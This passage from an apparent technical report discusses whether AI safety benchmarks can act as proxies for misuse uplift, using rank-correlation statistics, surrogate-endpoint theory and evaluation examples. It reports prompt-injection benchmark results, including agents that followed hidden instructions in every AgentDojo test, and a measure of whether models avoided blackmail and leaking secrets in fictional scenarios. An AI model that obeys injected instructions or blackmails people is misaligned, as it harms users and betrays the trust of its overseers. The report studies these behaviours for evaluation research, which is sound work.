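The result for BBQ accuracy was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than a bias test. This may be partly because the score includes questions with enough context to answer, which Ren and colleagues had already found to track capability. As a control, the researchers ran the same calculation on OR-Bench, which tests for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Its agreement with other over-refusal benchmarks was at least 0.52 higher than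 its agreement with any capability concept.

Of the bias benchmarks in the study, BBQ accuracy was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test can evidently be used for years to measure one thing while mostly ranking models on another. The same subtraction would work for an uplift proxy, with reference measures in place of the bias benchmarks, if enough models had reference values.

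### Different orders for the same agents

The tests described so far mostly involve answering questions. Tests of *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks, are closer to how a capable attacker might use a model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examined whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer ranks models. It covers up to 22 models from nine developers and four benchmarks, of which three had enough coverage to compare the same 18 models:

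- R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it.

The table gives ranks for five of the 18 models, where 1 is the safest. R-Judge's ranks are based on specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless.

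| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 (tied) | 4 | 16 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model on the panel, ranks first on AgentHarm and last or nearly last on the others. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by refusing or by being incompetent. This is a flaw in a measure of good behavior but arguably an advantage in a proxy for uplift, because an incompetent model gives an attacker little help whether or not it refuses.

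Noisy questions are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Random halves of each benchmark's items ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.96 after the standard correction for the shorter tests. Unusable output is a bigger concern. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid answers to only 116 of 300 InjecAgent items. Its score on those was 0.32, but its score over all 300 could be from 0.12 to 0.74, depending on how one counts the rest.

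Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found even less agreement among twelve newer models. They used AgentHarm and InjecAgent along with AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to reach a target. Their main statistic was Kendall's W, which extends the idea of ranking agreement to more than two rankings. With m rankings of n models and no ties,

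W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is found by adding up each model's ranks and summing the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. If the rankings are random, the average W is 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete data. This is below the average expected by chance, so there is no sign that the rankings share a common order. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo test.

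The exact value of W is somewhat uncertain because ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. With tied models given their average rank and the usual correction for ties applied, W for the published scores is about 0.19 instead of 0.10. Without InjecAgent, W is also about 0.19, below the 0.33 that three random rankings would average. The conclusion still holds, but it rests on three informative benchmarks and 11 models.

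The two tests of hidden instructions disagree sharply, which is more troubling than the low W. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had attack success rates of 0% on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result reflects a real weakness of capable agents that follow every instruction they find, and four of its five simulated workplaces ranked models consistently (τ_b from 0.76 to 0.92). Whatever the explanation, an evaluator who chose a test by its label would get opposite answers about these three models depending on which test they picked.

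### Agreement that survives an adjustment for capability

*Safety, or Just Capability?* also has the most direct data on whether agreement remains when capability is held fixed. Its index of capability is the average of each model's standardized scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

How closely R-Judge tracked the index's two components depended on the formula for its score:

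| R-Judge score, 20 models | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Balanced accuracy averages performance on unsafe and harmless records. Someone could use the same answers to report that R-Judge measures capability or that it doesn't, depending on which score they chose. Another problem with F1 is that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69 and outscores five of the 21 models with valid results.

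The researchers next computed partial correlations between the safety scores and three outside measures, controlling for the capability index. One measure was success at ordinary customer service tasks, which general capability should explain. The index correlated with it at 0.60, and no safety score explained a detectable amount more. But with about 19 models, the test could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so it could have missed a moderate link.

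Another outside measure was whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse in the original 21-model panel (ρ = −0.44). After the researchers added newer models, the correlation was −0.16 across all 40 models and slightly positive among the 19 new ones. The difference between the two panels could be due to chance.

The clearest result came from the remaining measure, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to get around their safeguards. Across 19 models, AgentHarm had a partial correlation of 0.72 with this test (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, from resampling developers rather than individual models). Capability was almost unrelated to the test results (ρ = 0.08), so it is very unlikely to explain the agreement.

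An evaluator would hope to see this pattern between a proxy and an uplift reference. It shows that two measures can agree for a reason other than general knowledge, at least when both involve the same behavior. But the agreement provides little evidence about uplift, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The result also depends on which models completed AgentHarm. Two didn't, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero. Each model ran only once per test, and the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat all the analyses as exploratory.

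Sharing a developer may also produce agreement. On the expanded panel, models with similar capability indexes differed widely in safety by developer. On a scale where 0 means no difference between developers, the effect size after adjustment was 0.34 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.57 for compliance with harmful requests. The researchers don't conclude that the developer causes these differences, since each developer contributed only a few models and the index omits skills such as planning. Still, if an evaluator adjusts only for capability, the remaining agreement may reflect a good deal of shared company policy.

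### A correlation that disappeared

Early in the same project, the researchers seemed to have found a trade-off between resisting harmful tasks and recognizing harmless behavior. Across seven models, AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64. One plausible explanation was that an overcautious model might refuse harmful tasks and also mistake harmless behavior for harmful behavior.

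Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven of these models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5. The result for all 18 is also uncertain, because leaving out a single developer changes it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which developer is left out.

The earlier correlation was stronger than many that researchers would consider worth reporting, and seven models is more than twice the number in any uplift trial with separate results for each model. The strongest pairwise result from Li and colleagues, a τ_b of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, should also be treated with caution. It is significant by itself (p = 0.016) but not after correcting for testing six pairs.

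### How many things safety benchmarks measure

With more models, researchers can ask how many hidden factors a set of benchmarks contains. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their method comes from the design of human exams and gives the chance that model m passes question j as

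P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. The researchers estimated an ability for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a few hidden factors that could explain the correlations.

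A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%, and the researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring models |
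| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so their rankings are nearly interchangeable. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so averaging all three would partly cancel out the differences between models. The refusal and truthfulness factors were almost unrelated (0.01), so at least in this comparison, no single property, including capability, ranks models the same way on every benchmark.

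The factors line up with the scoring methods in the last column rather than with the benchmarks' stated subjects. For example, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are both supposed to test the refusal of harmful requests, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. Given what the 56-benchmark study found about format, some of the structure may come from the graders rather than from the models' behavior. The researchers scored each benchmark in only one way, so they can't separate the effect of the grader from that of the questions.

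Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three factors, and that the factor names summarize a pattern rather than identify proven traits. They included no general capability benchmarks, so they couldn't check whether any factor just measures general capability. Truthfulness seems the most likely candidate, because TruthfulQA correlated at 0.81 with the capability score in *Safetywashing*, though that study used the multiple-choice version.

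They also showed that three tests of 25 questions each could reproduce the models' order on the three factors, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 on held-out models. Monitoring with tests this short would take very little effort. However, they note that a short test that reproduces a benchmark also misses whatever the benchmark fails to measure.

### What this means for an uplift proxy

These studies compare candidate proxies with one another, with capability indexes, or with other safety tests. None measures uplift, so none can identify the best proxy for it, but they can show which kinds of agreement an evaluator should distrust.

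Low agreement between two tests isn't a reason to reject either. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers it a mistake to validate safety benchmarks against each other at all, because they cover different harms and not one underlying competence. Uplift itself probably has at least two parts, what a model can do and what it is willing to do for an attacker. Suppose the two are independent and contribute equally:

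T = ability + willingness

A perfect test of ability and a perfect test of willingness would each correlate at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with uplift and at 0 with each other. An evaluator who dropped the test that disagreed with the rest would lose half the variance in uplift. Adding the two scores would recover all of it, which is another reason to combine proxies instead of keeping one.

Most of the benchmarks in these studies measure either a model's willingness to help or its ability to do so. Refusal tests measure willingness but give little information about whether the answer would have helped. Knowledge tests measure ability, but they rank a wide panel of models so similarly that the selection rule could hardly distinguish between the tests. AgentHarm combines both, since a model must be willing and able to finish a harmful task, but it has no human user and no comparison with what that user could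 do alone.

High agreement is more dangerous than low agreement because evaluators can mistake it for evidence that the proxy is valid. Evidence from capability benchmarks suggests that if a virology benchmark matched an uplift reference with a ρ of 0.8 on a wide panel of models, many tests with no biology in them would come close. The evaluator would learn more from how much the virology benchmark's ρ exceeded theirs than from the 0.8 itself.

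Measuring that margin requires models with both benchmark scores and uplift results, and very few exist so far. The earlier table of uplift results for individual models lists six, all versions of Claude. None is among the 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and only Claude Opus 4.6 is among the twelve that Li and colleagues tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had to exclude both from their comparisons across benchmarks because of missing data. Running the existing benchmarks on all six would be inexpensive, but no single trial has compared more than three of them.

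## Errors from few models, noisy scores and many candidates

A proxy and a reference can also agree by luck, with no hidden factor causing the match. The third premise is that this hasn't happened, which is hard to defend when a panel has only a few models. A lucky match becomes more likely as an evaluator tries more candidates and as the scores get noisier.

### How much tau varies by chance

Suppose a proxy has nothing to do with the reference, so every order of the n models is equally likely. Kendall's tau is then 0 on average, but on any one panel it will usually be somewhat above or below 0. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, give its exact variance for independent observations without ties. The standard deviation is the square root of this:

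SD(τ) = √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau between them is 0.29 for 8 models and 0.16 for 20. For Spearman's rho it is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models, which gives 0.38 and 0.23. It is 0.41 for seven models, so it is not very surprising that a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks on seven models disappeared on 18.

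The usual formulas for p-values also stop working on very small panels of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which compares language models as forecasters, uses exact permutation tests for groups of ten models or fewer. These tests count how many of the possible orders agree with the reference at least as well as the observed one. Three models have only six possible orders, so a worthless proxy would match the reference perfectly by chance one time in six. An uplift trial with three models therefore cannot give a p-value below one in six, however many people take part.

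### The best of many worthless candidates

The selection rule keeps the highest of several coefficients, which makes chance agreement more likely. With K independent worthless candidates, the winner's average tau is about SD(τ) times the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates that maximum is 1.87, so with 8 models the winner averages about 0.29 × 1.87 = 0.54. An exact count gives 0.53. The table uses the approximation, which is slightly too high for small panels.

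| Worthless candidates tried | Winner's average τ, 8 models | 20 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With 8 models, a single uninformative candidate has about a 5% chance of reaching a τ of 0.5, but the chance that at least one of 20 does is 67%. A useful proxy with an average τ of 0.5 would score below the best of 19 uninformative ones roughly half the time. With three models the rule fails, because on average about three of 20 uninformative candidates would match the reference perfectly by chance.

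One response is to require stronger agreement when there are more candidates. To keep the chance of any false match among the 20 candidates below 5%, an evaluator with 8 models would have to require a τ of at least 0.86, which allows only 2 of the 28 pairs of models to be ranked in the wrong order. Many useful proxies would fail. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go beyond what a user asked for, applies a strict correction for the number of tests to 36 correlations between benchmark scores on 16 models. One part of ProactBench correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before the correction and with none afterwards. But 13 of the 15 correlations among the existing benchmarks remained significant, so the correction mainly removed moderate correlations.

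Real candidates are rarely independent. Twenty benchmarks that all track general capability are closer to one or two independent tries than to 20, so the table is too pessimistic for them. But if general capability happens to line up with the reference on a small panel, all 20 will look good, and their number will wrongly seem like extra evidence.

### Choosing on some models and checking on others

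The winning proxy's τ is biased upward because the proxy was selected partly by luck. An unbiased estimate requires picking the proxy on one set of models and measuring its agreement on a separate set. A winner unrelated to the risk then has an average τ of 0 on the second set, however well it did on the first. This works only if the evaluator checks the winner alone, because trying the runner-up after the winner fails makes the second set part of the selection too.

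The drawback is that both sets are smaller than the full panel. If an evaluator splits 8 models in half, SD(τ) on each half is 0.49, and the chance that at least one of 20 worthless candidates perfectly matches the first half is 57%. The evaluator would usually catch that candidate by testing it on the second half, but would also reject many good proxies. Averaging the results over many different splits makes better use of the data, though there are still only 8 models.

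The second set should also contain models that aren't closely related to those in the first. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared 20 variants from one model family and found that pairs of variants got mostly the same questions right, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.94. If an evaluator chose a proxy using ten of these variants and checked it on the other ten, the check would almost repeat the original selection. In a stricter test, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* held out a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama models, and selected benchmark questions using only the others. The paper's preferred selection method still did best, but its lead over some other methods was no longer clear.

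### Why related models count for less

The formula for SD(τ) assumes that models are independent, so it understates how much τ varies by chance when several models come from one developer. Suppose a panel has 8 models, two from each of four developers, and each developer's models are next to each other in both rankings. If the order is otherwise random, SD(τ) is 0.43, compared with 0.29 from the formula. With two developers and four models from each, it is 0.59.

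Successive versions of one model may be worse still, because each version starts from the last. All six models with separate uplift figures are versions of Claude. Xie and Zhu studied an extreme case of this dependence, two unrelated random walks in which every value equals the previous one plus a random step. As the walks get longer, the standard deviation of τ between them settles at about 0.33 instead of shrinking to 0. With 2,000 observations, the usual 5% test counts any τ beyond ±0.029 as significant, so two unrelated walks would nearly always appear related. Model releases mostly improve, so they aren't pure random walks, but a shared upward trend makes accidental agreement even more likely.

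*Resampling by family* includes this dependence in the margin of error. Researchers draw whole families at random with replacement, include every model in each family they draw, and recompute the correlation. The spread of results over many repetitions gives an interval. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* resamples its 31 model families this way, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* resamples developers. Resampling can change the result substantially. For the adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance, treating the 19 models as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005. Resampling the eight developers gave a corresponding figure of 0.018, which the researchers treat as descriptive and not as a formal p-value.

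Resampling measures the uncertainty that comes from having few models but can't reduce it, and adding questions hardly helps. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark with 6,077 questions from 1,080 papers, found a ρ of 0.96 between its multiple-choice and open-response rankings of 11 models. The correlation between the scores themselves, rather than the ranks, was 0.96 among the seven models with downloadable weights but only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Four models are too few to tell whether that drop is real.

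### Noise in the scores

Random errors in the scores usually make a good proxy look worse than it is. A measure's *reliability* is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences and not noise:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the squared correlation shrinks by both reliabilities, an effect known as *attenuation*:

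observed r² = true r² × reliability of proxy × reliability of reference

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the true squared correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The observed squared correlation is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, so the correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.49.

For misuse uplift, most of the noise would come from the human trial, since most of the benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* had reliabilities of at least 0.96. Suppose an uplift study puts 75 people in each arm, about 10% of them succeed, and the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The noise variance is 0.1 × 0.9/75 = 0.0012 and the true variance is 0.0009, so the reliability is 0.43. Even if a benchmark's true scores tracked true uplift perfectly and its reliability were 0.96, its observed correlation with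 measured uplift would be only √(0.96 × 0.43) = 0.64. If the values are normally distributed, this corresponds to a τ of about 0.44, which is lower than the average τ for the best of 20 worthless candidates on 8 models.

An evaluator with a fixed number of participants might therefore do better to test more models with fewer people each. Eight arms of 75 people and 20 arms of 30 people both use 600 participants. With 20 arms, the perfect benchmark's expected τ drops to about 0.31, but SD(τ) drops further, from 0.29 to 0.16, so the expected τ is 1.9 standard deviations above 0 instead of 1.5. Ties are the main limit on this strategy, because with 30 people per arm and a 10% success rate, many arms would have the same number of successes.

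The reference's noise weakens every candidate's correlation by the same factor, which favors none of them but makes the gaps between them harder to see. A candidate's own noise lowers only its own correlation, so a short benchmark may rank below a long one that measures something less relevant. The evaluator could fix this by adding questions to the short one. Dividing by the reliabilities recovers the true value in the example (0.24/0.4 = 0.6), but it also magnifies any random error in the 0.24.

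### Errors that the proxy and the target share

If the two measures share errors, the observed agreement can be too high instead of too low. The most detailed study of how this affects the choice of a proxy is *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), which used 262 experiments on an online retail platform to compare 69 candidate proxies for profit. Each experiment applied a change to a random group of customers and compared them with a control group. Profit is slow to measure and noisy, so companies look for a faster metric, such as one based on browsing or orders, that changed in the same way as profit in past experiments.

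The errors are shared because both effects come from the same customers. If one group happens to contain more heavy shoppers, its orders and its profit will both look higher even if the change did nothing. Across experiments,

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of shared errors

Researchers at several technology companies have developed ways to subtract the second term. Provenzano asked whether this leads to a better ranking of the candidates, and showed with a simple example why it might not:

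| Candidate | True effects | Shared errors | Observed | After exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A is the better proxy, and both methods rank it first if the observed values are exact. But those values come from a limited number of experiments and contain random error. Subtracting the shared errors shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing this random error. The company would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two candidates correctly as often as it would without the subtraction. For instance, if the standard error of the gap is 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98% of the time and the corrected one about 69%.

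This works only because the better candidate also has the larger shared error. If the shared errors were 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the observed values would be 1.2 and 1.4. B would wrongly rank above A, and more experiments would only make that ranking look more certain. Earlier researchers expected cases like this. For example, people who click more tend to buy more, but a clickbait headline can raise clicks and lower purchases.

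To find out which case applied, Provenzano randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves, then compared each candidate's effects in one half with the effects on profit in the other. Different customers have independent errors, so shared error doesn't contribute to this agreement. The candidates' ranking by this agreement had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranking by shared error (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80), so the shared error was informative about which proxies were good. However, 55 of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and for those 14 alone the correlation was 0.50, with an interval that included 0.

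Provenzano then simulated archives that resemble the real one and have a known correct ranking. The table shows the percentage of candidate pairs that each method ordered correctly. Every correction used the exact error covariances, so none lost accuracy to poor estimates of them.

| Method | Shared error | 262 experiments | Unlimited experiments | 262 experiments, shared error set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
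| Slope, corrected for the candidate's own noise | Kept | 85.4% | 92.8% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary correlation | Kept | 81.7% | 90.9% | 60.2% |
| Slope, corrected for correlated noise | Partly removed | 78.8% | 93.0% | 80.7% |
| Slope after subtraction | Removed | 73.0% | 93.5% | 71.5% |
| Rescaled covariance after subtraction | Removed | 64.3% | 100% | 63.2% |

The last method would be perfect with unlimited data but is the worst of the five with 262 experiments. The ordinary correlation does well largely because of the shared error, and its accuracy drops to 60.2% without that error. Some correction can help, since the best method in the table removes the candidate's own noise but leaves the shared error in. However, the ordinary correlation, which has no correction, was better at picking out the best few candidates. It found 67% of the true top five, compared with 52% for the method that removes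 only the candidate's noise.

Results on held-out experiments broadly matched the simulation. Provenzano ranked the candidates on half of the experiments and checked on the other half whether decisions based on the higher-ranked ones led to more profit. Six of seven methods differed from the ordinary correlation in the predicted direction, although no single difference was statistically significant. The check had to use separate customers to make the decision and to measure the profit. Using the same customers for both raised the ordinary correlation's score from 0.25 to 0.56.

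### When correcting for shared errors pays

Correction helps when the shared error is misleading or uninformative, the target is measured reliably, and there are enough experiments. In Provenzano's data, the reliability of the profit effects was only 0.10, and at that level the slope after subtraction never beat the ordinary correlation in the main simulation, even with 1,000 experiments. At a reliability of 0.37, it beat the correlation once there were 1,000 experiments; at 0.60 it needed 262, and at 0.95 it needed 50. These thresholds changed when the simulation was calibrated differently, so they are only a rough guide.

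A few of the 262 experiments had extreme effects and dominated the correlations, so for the median candidate the full set carried only about as much information as ten equally influential experiments. Using tau or rho, which rank the effects first, would limit the influence of any one extreme value.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Evaluators who use the best estimate of each candidate's agreement may still not choose the best candidate. Adjusting for general capability may also lead them to choose a worse proxy. In the earlier worked example, the adjustment left S₂ and S₃ with equal partial correlations, although S₃ was a much better proxy on the wide panel. Random error on a small panel could therefore easily put S₂ first.

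Shared questions, formats and graders can produce shared errors in AI evaluations too, but there is less reason to think these errors are informative. In retail, the shared error reflects how closely the two metrics are related among customers, while a grader's preference for long answers has no such link to uplift. An evaluator who can't avoid the overlap can change the grader and check how much the correlation changes. AgentHarm and the test of harmful compliance both used graders from OpenAI. When the researchers instead used AgentHarm refusal rates judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

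The numerical thresholds don't apply to uplift studies. Provenzano had 262 experiments with a median of 2.25 million customers per group, enough to estimate the shared errors almost exactly. An uplift study has dozens of people per group and, so far, separate results for at most three models.

The study also differs from the selection rule in that its data points are changes to a product, so a good proxy is one that moves with profit when the company makes a change. The selection rule compares existing models, and a benchmark could rank those correctly without moving with uplift when a developer changes one of them.

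## Whether the proxy still works when a model is changed

The fourth premise is that the proxy will still track uplift when a developer changes a model, for example by adding a filter, making it unlearn some biology or retraining it to refuse more requests.

In the earlier worked example, uplift was the sum of general capability g and a risk-specific skill h, and the proxy S₁ measured only g. Suppose a developer retrains one model as a safeguard, which raises g by 0.5 and lowers h by 1. Uplift falls by 0.5, but S₁ rises by 0.5 on average, so a developer relying on S₁ would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made the model more dangerous.

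### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg studies when a company can release a change to a language-model product on the strength of automated tests. The alternative is an A/B test, a randomized experiment in which some users get the old version and others the new one. The paper separates four claims that people may have in mind when they call a test valid:

| Level | What it compares | Typical evidence |
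|---|---|---|
| Output | Single answers from a model | A judge's labels match human labels |
| Cross-system | Different models | A benchmark orders models as human preferences do |
| Unit | People within one trial | Proxy and outcome recorded for the same person |
| Trial | Changes to a system | Effects on proxy and outcome, over many changes |

Ranking agreement is cross-system evidence, but a decision about a safeguard needs trial-level evidence. *Trial-level surrogacy* is the property that a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the target, across many changes. If τ_S and τ_Y are a change's true effects on the proxy and the outcome, one measure of it is

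R² = corr(τ_S, τ_Y)²

An R² of 1 means the effect on the proxy determines the effect on the outcome, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The value applies only to one class of changes, such as edits to a prompt. Pooling classes can create a relationship that neither class has. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the effects on proxy and outcome are unrelated within each of two classes, and each effect has a variance of 1 there. But both effects average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling the classes gives a covariance of 9 and variances of 10, so R² = (9/10)² = 0.81.

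Schultzberg calls validation across models the extreme case of this mistake, because it pools systems with very different capabilities and then applies the result to small changes.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have long asked when a quick measurement can replace a slow one. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for this in 1989. Its central condition is that, once the surrogate S is known, the treatment Z gives no further information about the outcome Y:

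Y ⊥ Z | S

In an uplift trial, Z could be whether a participant has the original model or a version with a safeguard, S the quality of the participant's written plan, and Y success in the laboratory. The criterion would hold if people with equally good plans succeeded equally often, whichever version they had. An ordinary benchmark scores the model's answers rather than the participants' work, so no participant has both an S and a Y, and researchers can't check the criterion.

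Even a surrogate that passes this test may not predict the effects of changes. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion and trial-level surrogacy are independent, with a simple example in each direction. In the first, every change raises the proxy by 1 or 2 points, and the outcome depends on the change only through the proxy:

| Change | Effect on proxy | Effect on outcome per point of proxy | Effect on outcome |
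|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's criterion holds within all four trials. But if the four cases are equally likely, a new change that raises the proxy by either 1 or 2 points is as likely to lower the outcome as to raise it.

In the second example, every change has exactly the same effect on the proxy as on the outcome, so the effect on the proxy perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. But each person's proxy score also contains random noise unrelated to their outcome. If the treatment helps, and a treated and an untreated person have the same score, the noise was probably less favorable to the treated person's score, so the treated person will on average have the better outcome. Knowing who was treated therefore still helps predict the outcome once the score is known, and Prentice's criterion fails.

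One large uplift trial therefore can't establish trial-level surrogacy, however detailed its participant data. Researchers need many model changes, each with its effects on both the proxy and the outcome measured. In Schultzberg's simulations, a release rule meant to keep the share of harmful releases below 5% exceeded that limit in 20% of runs when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. None of the uplift trials described earlier compares a model with and without a particular safeguard.

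### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still make patients worse off. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a well-documented case. Ventricular arrhythmia, a kind of irregular heartbeat, is associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of cardiac death. Three drugs suppressed it, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias before anyone had tested whether they saved lives. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

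The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the drugs on heart attack survivors. It randomized patients whose arrhythmia had already responded to one of the drugs, so the surrogate had improved in all of them. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Later results showed that the third drug, moricizine, also raised the risk of death.

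Fleming and DeMets give four reasons why a surrogate may fail. Each has a plausible counterpart for AI safeguards, though the cases on the right are hypothetical:

| Why the surrogate fails | Possible case for misuse uplift |
|---|---|
| It isn't on the causal path to the outcome | A quiz score only reflects general capability |
| The treatment affects only the path that runs through the surrogate | Unlearning removes facts that a quiz tests, but the model can still troubleshoot experiments |
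| The treatment acts on paths that the surrogate misses | A filter reduces uplift, but evaluators test the model without it |
| The treatment has unintended effects of its own | Retraining a model to refuse also makes its remaining answers easier for novices to follow |

They consider unintended effects the most important reason. For example, across 50 trials, cholesterol-lowering treatments cut cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall deaths by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and overall deaths by 30%. Cholesterol was a misleading surrogate for overall deaths in the earlier trials as a group, but it correctly predicted the direction of simvastatin's effect. Similarly, a proxy that predicted the effects of refusal training might not predict the effects of unlearning.

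### The test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg turns trial-level surrogacy into a rule with three results: release the change, drop it, or run an A/B test. If X is the measured effect on the proxy, the company releases a change only when

P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α

where α is the risk it accepts of releasing something with no benefit or a harmful effect. It drops a change when the chance of a benefit is at most α, and tests everything else. In an invented example with an R² of 0.6 and α of 10%, the rule releases 14% of changes and drops 6%. The other 80% still need an A/B test, even though the proxy is much better than most evaluators could hope for.

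The paper also applies the rule to real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, the analysis used 183 experiments. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The estimated R² was only 0.023. Measurement noise can't explain the low value, because the estimate corrects for it and both effects were measured fairly reliably (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for clicks). The rule required a rating improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline without a trial, so it sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

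The weak relationship isn't surprising, since a headline that withholds the point can attract more clicks than a clear one. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The ten types of headline change also had only 9 to 27 experiments each, too few to rule out a useful relationship within any single type. The result is therefore poor evidence about automated tests in general, but it shows that a precise and sensible-looking score can have almost no value for the decision at hand.

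### A judge that errs differently on two versions

Many evaluators use a language model as a judge to grade answers. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the old and new versions of the tested model, the measured difference between them shrinks but keeps its sign. The sign can flip if the judge is less accurate on one version.

In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers from either version. It recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. The measured pass rates are

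old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

new: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding questions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Schultzberg proposes having people label a sample of answers from both versions to estimate the judge's error rates on each.

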